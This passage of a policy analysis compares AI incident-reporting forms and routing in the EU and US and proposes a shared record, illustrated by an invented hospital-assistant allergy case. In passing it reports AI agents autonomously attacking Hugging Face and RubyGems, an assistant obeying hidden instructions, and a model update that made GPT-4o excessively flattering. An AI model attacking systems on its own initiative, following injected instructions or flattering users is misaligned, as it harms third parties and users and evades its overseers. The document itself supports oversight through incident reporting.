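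A narrow standard like this can use categories that a general form lacks, such as failures of network switches or smart meters. But a telephone network's AI can cause harm that would not appear in an outage report. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy*, warn that a model trained on data from well-served areas may reinforce existing inequalities. Customers in other areas might notice only a slow connection.

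The OECD's influence is easier to trace than the use of its form. Dixon and Frase adopted its definition of an incident and its categories of harm, and the ITU draft aims to be compatible with the OECD's work. The OECD also asked national authorities to try the 29 criteria, and planned to test them itself by opening its incidents monitor to public submissions. But adopting a form is a much bigger step than borrowing a definition, and India and the EU have both written their own forms.

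TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way to Report AI* describes an industry proposal for reporting agent incidents, made by a group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies may be more willing to use a form they helped write, but they will have to enter the same incident twice unless the form's fields correspond to those that regulators use.

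## The EU's forms and its report-once platforms

The EU has two forms of its own for AI incidents, and their fields don't match either. One is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the other is for the most capable general-purpose models. If a company builds a hiring tool on one of those models and the tool causes a serious incident, the company may have to send the first form to a national authority while the model's developer sends the second to the AI Office.

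### The form for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template with five sections.

| Section | Main fields |
|---|---|
| 1. Administration | Receiving authority and its reference number; dates; type of report; type of harm; who is reporting; earlier reports under other laws |
| 2. The system | Registration number in the EU's database of AI systems; name and purpose; serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
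| 3. The incident | Description, including the likely cause; number of users affected; operator; remedial action; the first person to report it |
| 4. The provider's analysis | Preliminary findings, planned investigations, root causes, review of the risk assessment |
| 5. General comments | Free text |

Much of this looks borrowed from medical devices. There are boxes for batch numbers and firmware, which would precisely identify a faulty scanner, and one label uses "manufacturer" where the AI Act uses "provider". For an AI assistant, an investigator would rather know the underlying model, its standing instructions and the tools connected to it, but there are no fields for these. The software company in the invented hospital case could fill in every box without naming the model's developer.

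The date fields are better because the provider gives separate dates for the incident, its detection, the company's realisation that it was reportable, and the report itself. With those four dates, the Philadelphia police and Anthropic could at least have identified the point they disagreed on. The detection field is labelled "date and time", but its format has room only for a date, even though the time could help to match two reports.

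The receiving authority's reference number connects a follow-up to the first report, and the registration number identifies the product more reliably than a brand name. But the reference number doesn't link reports across countries, because a provider must report to the authority in each country where the incident happened. A tool that rejected women in five countries would produce five reference numbers. The provider can also state that it has already reported the incident under another law, and to whom, but there is no field for the other authority's case number. An official would know that a second report existed but would have to search for it.

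A report can be initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined. There are two kinds of final report, one for incidents that turned out to be reportable and one for those that did not. A provider that files the second kind must explain why. This sensibly lets a provider report early on a suspicion and withdraw later, while the authority keeps the reasons.

The only figure for an incident's scale is the "estimated number of users affected". The user of a hiring tool is the employer, so a tool that wrongly rejected 3,000 applicants for one firm might have a single affected user. The applicants would appear only if the provider mentioned them in the description.

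### The form for general-purpose models

The second template appeared on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the voluntary Code of Practice. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a developer must report to the best of its knowledge:

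- the start and end dates, or the best approximations
- the harm and the people it affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's part in it
- the developer's response
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do
- a root-cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
- connected patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses

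The first seven belong in the initial report. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report. It then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If OpenAI had filed its first report on the July break-in on 25 July, updates would have been due by 22 August and 19 September. How long the updates continue depends on when the incident counts as resolved, which could be when the agents stopped, when Hugging Face had cleaned its servers, or when OpenAI had changed its training.

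| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | National authority where the incident happened | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Uncertain dates | No option | Approximations allowed |
| People harmed who aren't users | Only in the description | A separate item |
| Inputs and outputs | No field | Part of the root-cause analysis |
| Near misses | No field | Only if connected to a serious incident |
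| Status of the report | Five options | Apparently no field |
| Next update | On a date the provider gives | Every four weeks |

The form for general-purpose models is much better for finding causes, while the form for high-risk systems is better for filing. Because the whole procedure depends on whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, act legal was surprised to find no clear field for this. An official with three reports on one incident would have to work out their order from the dates and contents.

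Developers can also group similar incidents in one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Anthropic's 20 visa applications, for example, could go into a single report. That saves everyone work, but the AI Office could no longer count incidents by counting reports.

The Code requires developers to keep their documentation for at least five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs. An investigator could therefore return to a case long after the final report.

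### A draft, and a postponed duty

The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73, the reporting rule for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice of 26 September, presented a draft along with the template and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The guidance still appears to be a draft, and parts of it are unfinished. An example about medical devices is only an ellipsis in brackets, and the passage on the Commission's role is one line of notes about an alert system.

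In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendments postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its starting date of 2 August 2026 seems not to have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. Article 73 will therefore probably require few reports, if any, before December 2027, so the form for general-purpose models is the one that matters for now.

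The delay at least leaves time to correct the draft template. Two more boxes would be enough to record the other authority's case number and the name of the underlying model.

### What Article 73 leaves to other laws

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, if a provider of a listed high-risk system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it has to report only infringements of fundamental-rights law to the AI authority. The same applies to AI in medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers these rules sector by sector.

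| AI system | Incidents reportable under Article 73 | Where other incidents go |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | All serious incidents | – |
| Diagnostic software that is a medical device | Rights infringements only | Medical-device authority |
| A bank's credit scoring | Rights infringements only | Financial supervisor |
| Control of power, water or traffic | Rights infringements only | Authorities for cyber security and critical services |
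| A safety system in a lift | All serious incidents | Perhaps also the product authority, so the provider reports twice |
| AI in a car or aircraft | None | Transport authorities |

This spares companies some duplicate reports, but much depends on what counts as "equivalent". NIS2, the EU's general cyber security law, defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on a computer network. Suppose an AI system advises a water company to put off replacing a pipe. The pipe bursts and a man drowns in his basement, while the rest of the town still has water. The computers worked and the supply was barely affected, so neither NIS2 nor the law on critical services clearly requires a report. On the draft's reading, the provider doesn't have to report the death under Article 73 either.

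The Act exempts only providers who are themselves subject to an equivalent duty, whereas the draft treats whole sectors as exempt. For example, a water company may have to report to a cyber security authority while the firm that sold it the software does not.

The draft also appears inconsistent. In one passage, the Commission writes that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it. In another, it limits reporting for AI in critical infrastructure to rights infringements. If the second passage prevails, the Act's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure will seldom apply, because the systems most likely to cause such a disruption will be exempt from reporting it.

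The remaining category, rights infringements, is small because the Commission would limit it to significant interference with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people. A single false match would probably not qualify, so someone could fill in most of the OECD's form for an arrest like that of the man from Atlanta, even though the incident would fall outside the EU's.

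The main loss is the comparison between sectors. If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device, the report of the man's late treatment goes only to the device authority. National AI authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, but they can't pass on this report because they never received it. If a bank's assistant on the same model also obeys hidden instructions, the officials best placed to notice the connection wouldn't know about the hospital. Device reports may not supply the missing facts later, either, if they are as sparse as the American ones.

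The Commission has promised to explain how Article 73 fits with data protection law, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. Until it does, the hospital and its suppliers have to work this out themselves.

Article 73 is also designed to produce two accounts of one event. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority, and the Commission interprets this as a 24-hour deadline. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authority. The draft's examples of this include software updates and changes to log files. A provider that wants to roll back a dangerous assistant should therefore notify the authority first, though it needn't wait for permission.

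### One report for 27 countries

European cyber security regulators have gone further with routing reports. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use a Single Reporting Platform to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, explains the procedure.

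Suppose an Irish company sells a desktop AI assistant in Ireland, France and Poland. At 10:00 on 1 March it learns that attackers are using a flaw in the assistant to steal files. It releases a patch on 10 March.

| Deadline | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:00 (24 hours) | An early warning |
| 4 March, 10:00 (72 hours) | A notification with general information and a first assessment |
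| 24 March (14 days after the patch) | A final report |

For a severe incident, such as a break-in at the server that distributes the assistant's updates, the final report would be due one month after the 72-hour notification.

The company logs in, selects the Irish computer security incident response team (CSIRT) because its main establishment is in Ireland, and fills in the form. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the Irish team. The Irish team passes it to its French and Polish counterparts, so the company writes one report when it might otherwise have needed three. The national teams then share some of the information with the authorities that supervise products.

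The Irish team can delay forwarding the report in exceptional circumstances. According to the European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the grounds must relate to cyber security, and a regulation the Commission adopted in December 2025 sets the conditions. A delay is easy to justify when no patch exists, because each additional recipient could leak the details, but France and Poland can't warn anyone in the meantime.

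ENISA defines the first kind of event as exploitation by a "malicious actor". Lawyers could dispute whether an AI agent that exploits a flaw on its own initiative counts as one, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without any human telling them to. In practice, a manufacturer that sees an attack will rarely know who or what is behind it, and would be wise to report it.

"Report once" also covers only a single law, because the platform connects the authorities that apply that law in different countries. If the stolen files contain personal data, the Irish company must notify a data protection authority separately, and ENISA describes no step that sends a copy to the AI Office.

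There is little experience to judge the platform by. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed three days after the deadline that it was running, so ENISA delivered it on time. A manufacturer that discovered a severe incident on the first day would have had until mid-October to finish its reports, which leaves only a few weeks of completed cases. Nine days later, Muncaster (2026), in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*, reported that the EU's Court of Auditors had criticised how the bloc responds to major cyber incidents. The auditors can hardly have tested a platform that was twelve days old, but gaps in sharing can persist after its launch if authorities are reluctant to pass information on.

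### The single entry point in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission wants to extend the idea from one law to several. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would create a single entry point, also run by ENISA. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would affect NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, the directive on critical entities, the regulation on electronic identification, and the Cyber Resilience Act.

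The AI Act is missing from that list. *Regulatory Simplification*, a post by the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included". The hospital could therefore use the entry point to report the leaked files as a data breach and the attack as a cyber incident, but the software company would still have to report the buried chest-pain message elsewhere.

The proposal would change where reports go more than what they contain. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the triggers, required information and deadlines for NIS2 would stay the same. ENISA would check the format and forward each report to the national authorities that already receive it. This aim is modest and probably realistic, because agreeing on where to send a report is much easier than getting six groups of regulators to agree on what an incident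 is.

Officials presented more details of the planned platform in February. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* that companies would keep their direct ties with national regulators and that member states would have a formal role in design and oversight. In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026). CENTR, an association of national internet registries, has published an argument against a central EU entry point.

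The entry point is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) says the package includes a new approach to reporting cyber and data incidents. The Council will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Those negotiations would be the obvious time to add the AI Act to the entry point. The argument for waiting is that Article 73 has no final guidance and hardly any reports to route, but adding a seventh law once the system is finished may be harder than leaving room for it now.

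### American equivalence clauses and a format for banks

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is designed to spare companies repeated reports by having agencies share them, rather than through a central portal. Once the final rules are in force, companies in critical sectors must report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. A company is exempt if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time, and that agency has an agreement with CISA and a way to pass the report on.

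Article 73 lacks the last condition. Both laws accept a report made to another authority, but CISA still sees that report. The EU's AI authorities give up their own report on a medical device or a power grid with no similar guarantee that the other authority will send them a copy.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published a study of how to make federal cyber reporting more consistent. The department proposed a model definition of a reportable incident, a standard 72-hour deadline and a model form, and suggested that the government look into a single portal. It also asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to harmonisation. An agency can adopt a model form by itself, but only Congress can change a deadline or definition set by statute.

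California's SB 53 has an AI-specific equivalence clause. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose it.

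The October guidance from the three federal agencies could therefore become a designated standard. Its definition of a control incident, unlike California's, would have covered the July break-in. But a designated standard need not require developers to report to California. Cal OES could end up with stricter rules for developers but fewer reports, unless it also arranged for the federal agencies to send it copies.

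In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published a common format for reporting computer failures and other operational incidents at banks and similar firms. The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) has sections for the report itself, the incident, its impact and its closure, and comes in a machine-readable version. FIRE creates no duty to report and no central database. Each authority decides whether to adopt it and how much of it to use.

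Two supervisors might therefore require different parts of FIRE, and a bank would still send two reports. But a field that appeared in both would have the same meaning, so the bank's software could fill it in once. Of the designs, this is the easiest to ignore, but for AI it may also be the easiest to start with, because no authority has to trust another or give up a report.

### A hub or mutual recognition

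If the July break-in happened again under all the planned rules, eight public bodies in Europe and the United States could each expect a report. To recognise reports made to one another, they would need 28 agreements between pairs, whereas a hub would need eight connections. A hub also suits reporters who don't know whom to tell, such as the OpenAI staff who emailed an Australian government inbox, or a patient's family.

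A hub can assign one event number before anyone removes the confidential details, which would solve much of the matching problem. EudraVigilance already routes reports of drug side effects. But a central store of unpatched software flaws from the whole EU would be far more useful to criminals than a file of side effects. ENISA's platform has security measures, and national teams can delay sharing, but the first copy still goes to a central system. A hub that forwarded reports and kept only an index of event numbers, dates and recipients would be a less attractive target. It would also be less useful to analysts, who would have to request the reports from the authorities that held them.

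Confidentiality becomes harder to protect with every recipient. A company may speak freely to a response team that is helping it stop an attack, but much less freely if an authority that can fine it will read the same paragraph. Sending each authority only the fields it has a right to see would help, provided the important facts aren't all in one free-text description, but both EU forms for AI would put many of them there.

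Reporting may also put legal privilege at risk. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often commission the technical investigation, partly so that opponents in court can't demand the results. Giving those results to a regulator may forfeit that protection. Under CIRCIA, sending a report to CISA doesn't waive privilege, and people who sue the company can't use the report itself as evidence, though they can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways. The EU's templates offer weaker protection. The form for high-risk systems includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed, and the Commission takes a similar position on general-purpose models. However, act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice, which seems reasonable because a statement on a form doesn't bind a judge.

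Mutual recognition only works between duties that overlap. A report due in 15 days can't replace one due in 72 hours, so companies would end up meeting the shortest deadline and the broadest definition in the group. The deadlines also start running at different moments, such as when a company "becomes aware" of an event or "reasonably believes" that it has happened. A hub could handle this by accepting a short warning first and releasing later instalments to each authority as they fell due. That would be simpler than asking for everything within 24 hours, when a company knows almost nothing. But an authority with a 15-day deadline might then receive a rough early account it hadn't asked for, and would have to avoid treating it as an admission of fault.

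No hub is likely to cover both the EU and the US, because no institution could have authority over both the AI Office and Cal OES. The choice between them is therefore sharing or recognition. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators abroad, but only where necessary and under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. That arrangement has to be in place before the next incident, and it would have to bind every office to which an American agency might pass the file. Until then, OpenAI could send the EU a complete account and the US government a short one, and neither could count on seeing what the other had received.

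## What the cases share, and a common record built from them

To share reports, two authorities need records that their software can compare. The table shows six existing designs side by side. One is FIRE, the banking format, which the FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines field by field.

| | Drug reports (E2B) | US crash reports | FIRE | AI Incident Database | OECD form | EU draft for high-risk AI |
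|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent case number | Worldwide number that later senders keep | Report number and shared incident number | The firm's own incident number | Incident number | None | A different one from each authority |
| Versions | Yes | Yes | Initial, intermediate, final | None listed | None | Initial, follow-up, final |
| Linked reports | Yes, with the reason in free text | Yes, for the same crash | Yes, to related incidents | Yes, by incident | None | Names other laws, without case numbers |
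| Coded terms | MedDRA | Some fields | Fixed lists | Several taxonomies | Fixed lists, mostly without codes | Types of harm |
| Causality | Several opinions with authors and methods | No separate field | The firm's view | Some labels | One submitter's view | The provider's view |
| Exposure data | Separate sales data | Mileage, in California only | Only the scale of the incident | None | None | None |
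| Routing | Central databases forward copies | To the regulator | Fields for recipients and forwarding | Open to anyone | None | National authority tells the Commission |

All six cases have a field for what happened and when, and five have some kind of case number. In drug safety and banking the sender issues the number, so it exists before any authority has opened the file. In the EU draft each authority issues its own. AI reports probably need both a report number from the sender and an event number from whoever establishes that several reports concern the same event.

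The designs differ most in how they record causality. Only E2B can record conflicting judgments from two people about what caused an incident. The designs are equally weak at recording exposure, so developers would have to file usage figures separately.

FIRE discourages the regional fields that E2B allows. It has 87 items, 39 of them optional, and the FSB asks authorities that want full alignment to add no others, because each local addition makes more work for a bank that reports in several countries. FIRE also doesn't set common triggers or deadlines for reporting, which made agreement much easier.

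### The core

The proposed record has a small core for everyone, a module for each regime, and links between reports. The core has twelve groups of fields.

| Core field | Case that supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and version | E2B's creation date marks the latest version of a drug report | Small, because software fills it in |
| Event number and links | American crash reports share an incident number | Someone has to check each match |
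| Reporter, developer and deployer, with their roles | E2B separates suspect drugs from others the patient took | Developers may not want to name customers |
| System and model identity | OpenAI's internal model had three descriptions | Suppliers must say what is inside a product |
| Version | One update made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Developers must number every change, including unannounced ones |
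| Configuration | ChatGPT's instructions and software cut the models' attacks more than a hundredfold | Bulky, and useful to attackers |
| Dates of the event, detection, awareness and report | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police counted from different days | May show that a company was slow |
| Harm code, with the reporter's own words | MedDRA counts "queasy" and "felt sick" together | Training, and disagreements between coders |
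| Causality opinions, each with an author, method and date | E2B keeps the reporter's and company's views apart | Lawyers may advise silence |
| Evidence preserved, and until when | RubyGems waited four months to learn whose agents had attacked it | Storage and privacy |
| Access rights for each field | European rules restrict where drug-case narratives can go | Hard to agree on and to program |
| Short description | Codes miss whatever nobody foresaw | Someone must redact it |

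Few of these fields need an answer on the first day. According to *FIRE Field Reference* (2025), an online index of the banking format, a bank must complete 19 items in its first report, 33 in an intermediate one and 48 in the final one. The first AI report could require only four: who is reporting, what happened, roughly when, and the product's name as the reporter knows it. Reporters could enter "unknown" in every other field.

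The configuration section needs separate entries for what an agent could do and what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the tools an agent could use from those it used, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised. If an assistant had permission to send email but never sent any, the permission was a hazard but did not cause the incident. They would also record whose identity and permissions the agent was using, and the chain of people or agents that had passed the task to it.

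The evidence field would list only what evidence exists, who has it and when they plan to delete it. The logs would stay with the company unless an investigator asked for them. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction between evidence a company keeps and information it discloses, though they consider where to draw the line an open question.

### Identifying the model and the system

Software companies already have the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and where they came from. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on an SBOM for AI. According to SecurityWeek, the listed elements include the system's name, producer, version and components, and each model's name, identifier, version, producer, timestamp and hash.

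A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights changes the hash, so if two companies' model files have the same hash, the companies are almost certainly running the same weights. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a sample record for a tool that predicts cancer risk. The tool is version 3.2.1 and the model inside it is version 1.4.2, and each has its own hash. Incident reports also need to identify the tool and the model separately, because a company can change the software around a model without changing the model.

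A hospital that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the model's file, so it can't calculate the hash. The model's provider would have to attach a version identifier to every answer and keep a list matching each identifier to a hash, and the assistant's maker would have to log the identifiers. The hash of the weights also doesn't identify the instructions or tools in use. If a customer retrains a model on its own data, the hash changes, though most of the behaviour may not. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the G7 guidance includes "model lineage", which could connect the customised model to its parent.

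The practical difficulty is getting companies to produce these lists. Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, write that SPDX 3.0, a common SBOM format, supports AI models and datasets, but that few tools generate compliant records automatically. They built one that combines fixed search rules with language models. Such tools can collect only what developers have written down. For example, the generator in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and extracts its description, licence and configuration, where available.

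An incident report only needs to cite the list for the version involved. If the developer has never made a list, the reporter can give a name and version in words, as in drug reports when a medicine has no standard identifier.

Companies are easier to identify than models. FIRE accepts the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that works across countries. Because not every firm has one, FIRE also accepts local registration numbers or plain text. AI reports could use the same codes for developers and deployers.

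### Modules and links

Each module would hold one regime's legal test, its deadline and the questions that only its authority needs to ask.

| Module | Legal question | Extra fields |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Did the device contribute to a serious injury? | Treatment, device registration, recall or repair |
| Data protection | Did someone lose control of personal data? | Number of people, types of data, who obtained it |
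| Cyber security | Did an attack compromise a product or service? | Method of entry, affected products, state of the patch |
| General-purpose models | Did the model lead to serious harm, directly or indirectly? | Inputs and outputs, failed safeguards, related near misses |

The answer to the legal question belongs in the module, with the date and the version of the rule. Deadlines would go there too. Abraham and colleagues suggest scaling them from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, but the core would work whether or not authorities agreed on deadlines.

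The authority that receives a report can also change. Pustozerova and colleagues write that under the amended AI Act, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Reporting software should therefore look up the recipient in the module's current rules.

Authorities will want to add questions, and a total ban like FIRE's would probably drive some of them away. They could add fields to their own modules as long as they registered each one in a public list, so that other authorities with the same question could reuse it. ICH's numbering system would suit this. Training material from ICH (2026) shows that Europe and the FDA each have their own branch of identification numbers, so software can't confuse an American code list with a European one.

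Each record would link to its duplicates, recurrences and variants, with a code giving the reason for each link. FIRE already treats a separate repeat of an incident as a new incident that cites the old one. It also lets a firm reopen a resolved incident if the firm finds that the incident never ended.

### A missed allergy, from first report to correction

An invented case shows how the parts work together. A hospital in Ghent uses WardNote, an assistant that summarises patients' records for doctors. Its maker sells it as a medical device and built it on Model Q, another company's general-purpose model. At 08:40 on 4 May, WardNote summarises a woman's record and leaves out her penicillin allergy. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin. She has a severe reaction and spends three days in intensive care.

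Four reports follow. The model's provider hears about the case from WardNote's maker.

| | Hospital | Patient | Device maker | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 5 May | 9 May | 12 May | 15 May |
| Recipient | Device authority | Device authority, by web form | Device authority | AI Office |
| Product | WardNote, version unknown | "The hospital's computer" | WardNote 4.1.2, using Model Q | Model Q, with version and hash |
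| Time of event | 4 May, 08:40 | 4 May, morning (estimated) | 4 May, 08:40 | 4 May, 06:40 UTC |
| Request number | Unknown | Unknown | 7F31-09 | 7F31-09 |
| Harm | Severe allergic reaction | "I nearly died" | Severe allergic reaction | Serious harm to health |
| Suspected cause | Assistant omitted the allergy | Doctor didn't read her file | Model omitted the allergy | Unknown |

The device authority can match the hospital's report with the maker's by product and time. The patient gave only the hospital's name and a date, so an official telephones the hospital before linking her report. The provider's report went to a different authority and names neither the hospital nor the maker. But it has the same request number as the maker's report, and the times also match, since 06:40 UTC is 08:40 in Ghent. To find this match, the authorities need an index of request numbers that both can search.

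The device authority gives the event a number and forwards the permitted fields to the AI Office. FIRE has fields that record who forwarded a report and to whom. The FSB also wants authorities to tell the original sender when they forward a report, so WardNote's maker would know that the AI Office had its report.

By 18 May the authorities have one merged case. On 2 June the maker sends an update saying that an April change to WardNote had made it cut long records to the latest 60 pages before sending them to the model. The woman's allergy was in an older entry, so Model Q never received it. The summary never mentioned the allergy in 200 replays with the shortened record, but did in 198 of 200 replays with the full record.

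| Field | Merged case, 18 May | After the update of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | EV-2041 | Same |
| Reports | Four | Four, one with a second version |
| System and model | WardNote 4.1.2; Model Q, with version and hash | Same |
| Configuration | WardNote sends the patient's record to the model | WardNote sends only the latest 60 pages |
| Role of Model Q | Suspect | Involved, but no longer the main suspect |
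| Harm | Severe allergic reaction | Same |
| Maker's opinion | Model omitted the allergy: probable | WardNote removed the allergy: certain; earlier opinion kept |
| Provider's opinion | Conditional, waiting for the maker's logs | Same until the provider revises it |
| Patient's opinion | Doctor should have read the file | Same |
| Evidence | Both companies' logs, kept for five years | Also 400 replays |
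| Failure number | None yet | F-118: record cut short |

The correction changes who needs a warning. In May the suspected cause was a model that hundreds of other companies might use, but in June it is a single update to WardNote, and the maker can list the hospitals that installed it. The two bad summaries made from the full record suggest that Model Q sometimes drops an allergy by itself, a separate hazard that the AI Office may want to ask about. The patient also has a point, because a doctor who opened the full record would have seen the allergy. The hospital's habit of relying on summaries therefore contributed to the error.

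Nobody needs to see everything.

| Field | Device authority | AI Office | National AI authority | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event number and harm code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Exact | Exact | Exact | Quarter only |
| WardNote and Model Q versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's name and medical details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | With personal details removed | No | No |
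| Instructions and tool permissions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Causality opinions | All | All | Latest from each author | Latest, after review |

The national AI authority gets a short copy, though it would receive nothing about this case under the Commission's draft guidance. The data protection authority gets no report because no outsider obtained the woman's file. If someone later found the logs on a public server, the hospital would complete the data protection module under the same event number.

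### Objections

It may be too early to standardise. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising it continually would make one year's figures hard to compare with another's. Keeping such lists outside the core, as drug regulators do with MedDRA, reduces these problems. A harder question is whether "deployer" or "model" will still have a clear meaning when agents assemble other agents as they run. Sidhu and colleagues let reporters repeat the system fields for every system involved, which helps as long as someone can list the systems.

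Small firms would struggle if each had to build its own reporting software. Drug regulators have largely solved this by supplying it themselves. Brazil's system lets a company enter a case in an online form, save it as a standard file, and reload that file later to add more without retyping the case. Before the launch, 13 companies tried the system in three pilots. The FDA offers a website that checks a test file and shows the errors immediately. An AI authority could do the same, but it would have to pay for the software and for staff to answer questions. WardNote's maker would also need Model Q's provider to supply the version and hash. The FSB suggests that banks could agree with their suppliers to use FIRE for incidents further down the supply chain, and a device maker could put a similar clause in its contract.

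Companies may choose codes that make them look good. WardNote's maker could record "incomplete summary" where the hospital recorded "severe allergic reaction". An authority with four reports can see the difference and ask about it, but an authority with only one can't. This is a reason to accept reports from patients and staff even when companies already have to report. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Abraham and colleagues want governments to support independent databases, which could be used to check industry reports against other accounts. Authorities could also recode a random sample of each company's cases.

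Attackers can also exploit the reporting fields. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, someone who knows which fields a report contains could design an attack that leaves nothing to enter in them. Someone could also attack a company just to force it to disclose its secrets in the resulting report. Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect those secrets, because a competitor could file carefully chosen false reports and use them with the totals to work out what another company reported.

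They propose avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough to contain many cases. That conflicts with the evidence from drug safety, where the narrative lets a reader check the codes. The record can allow for both privacy and checking by keeping the description for the investigating authority and publishing only broad codes. In the allergy case, "hospital assistant, allergic reaction, Ghent, 4 May" would identify the hospital to anyone who worked there, so the public version should give neither the city nor the day. The exact instructions and permissions should stay restricted at least until the maker has fixed the fault.

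Fear of exposure may also keep companies from reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation rules, which provide for both compulsory and voluntary reports, require identifying details to be removed, and protect those who report from punishment. But anonymizing reports is easier in aviation, where many airlines fly the same aircraft. If only one company makes an AI model, naming the model identifies the company.

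A single schema would hide real differences between laws if its core had a yes-or-no field for "AI incident". Without that field, each module can record its own answer, and an official who wants a total has to choose a definition first. Adding up all the records and publishing the sum as the number of AI incidents would hide the differences again, so anyone who publishes a total should always state which module or definition it uses.

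### Who could maintain the record

Someone has to decide when a term such as "severe allergic reaction" needs a new code, and what happens to the old one. ICH handles this sensibly. When it revises a code list, the list keeps its identification number and gets a new version. Each code has a flag that lets ICH mark it as no longer current without deleting it, so old reports remain readable. The lists need continual upkeep, and RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026) reports another update to the E2B guide and code lists in January.

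Four kinds of organisation could do this for AI.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD | Other forms already borrow its definition of an incident | Its own form lacks case numbers, versions and links, and it can't require anyone to use it |
| Standards bodies such as ISO and the ITU | E2B rests on an ISO standard, and the ITU has a draft for telecommunications | Slow |
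| A national agency such as NIST | Technical staff who could test software | Other countries may not accept its decisions, and its budget may be small |
| A council of regulators, like ICH | The authorities that use the record would control it | Nobody has set one up for AI |

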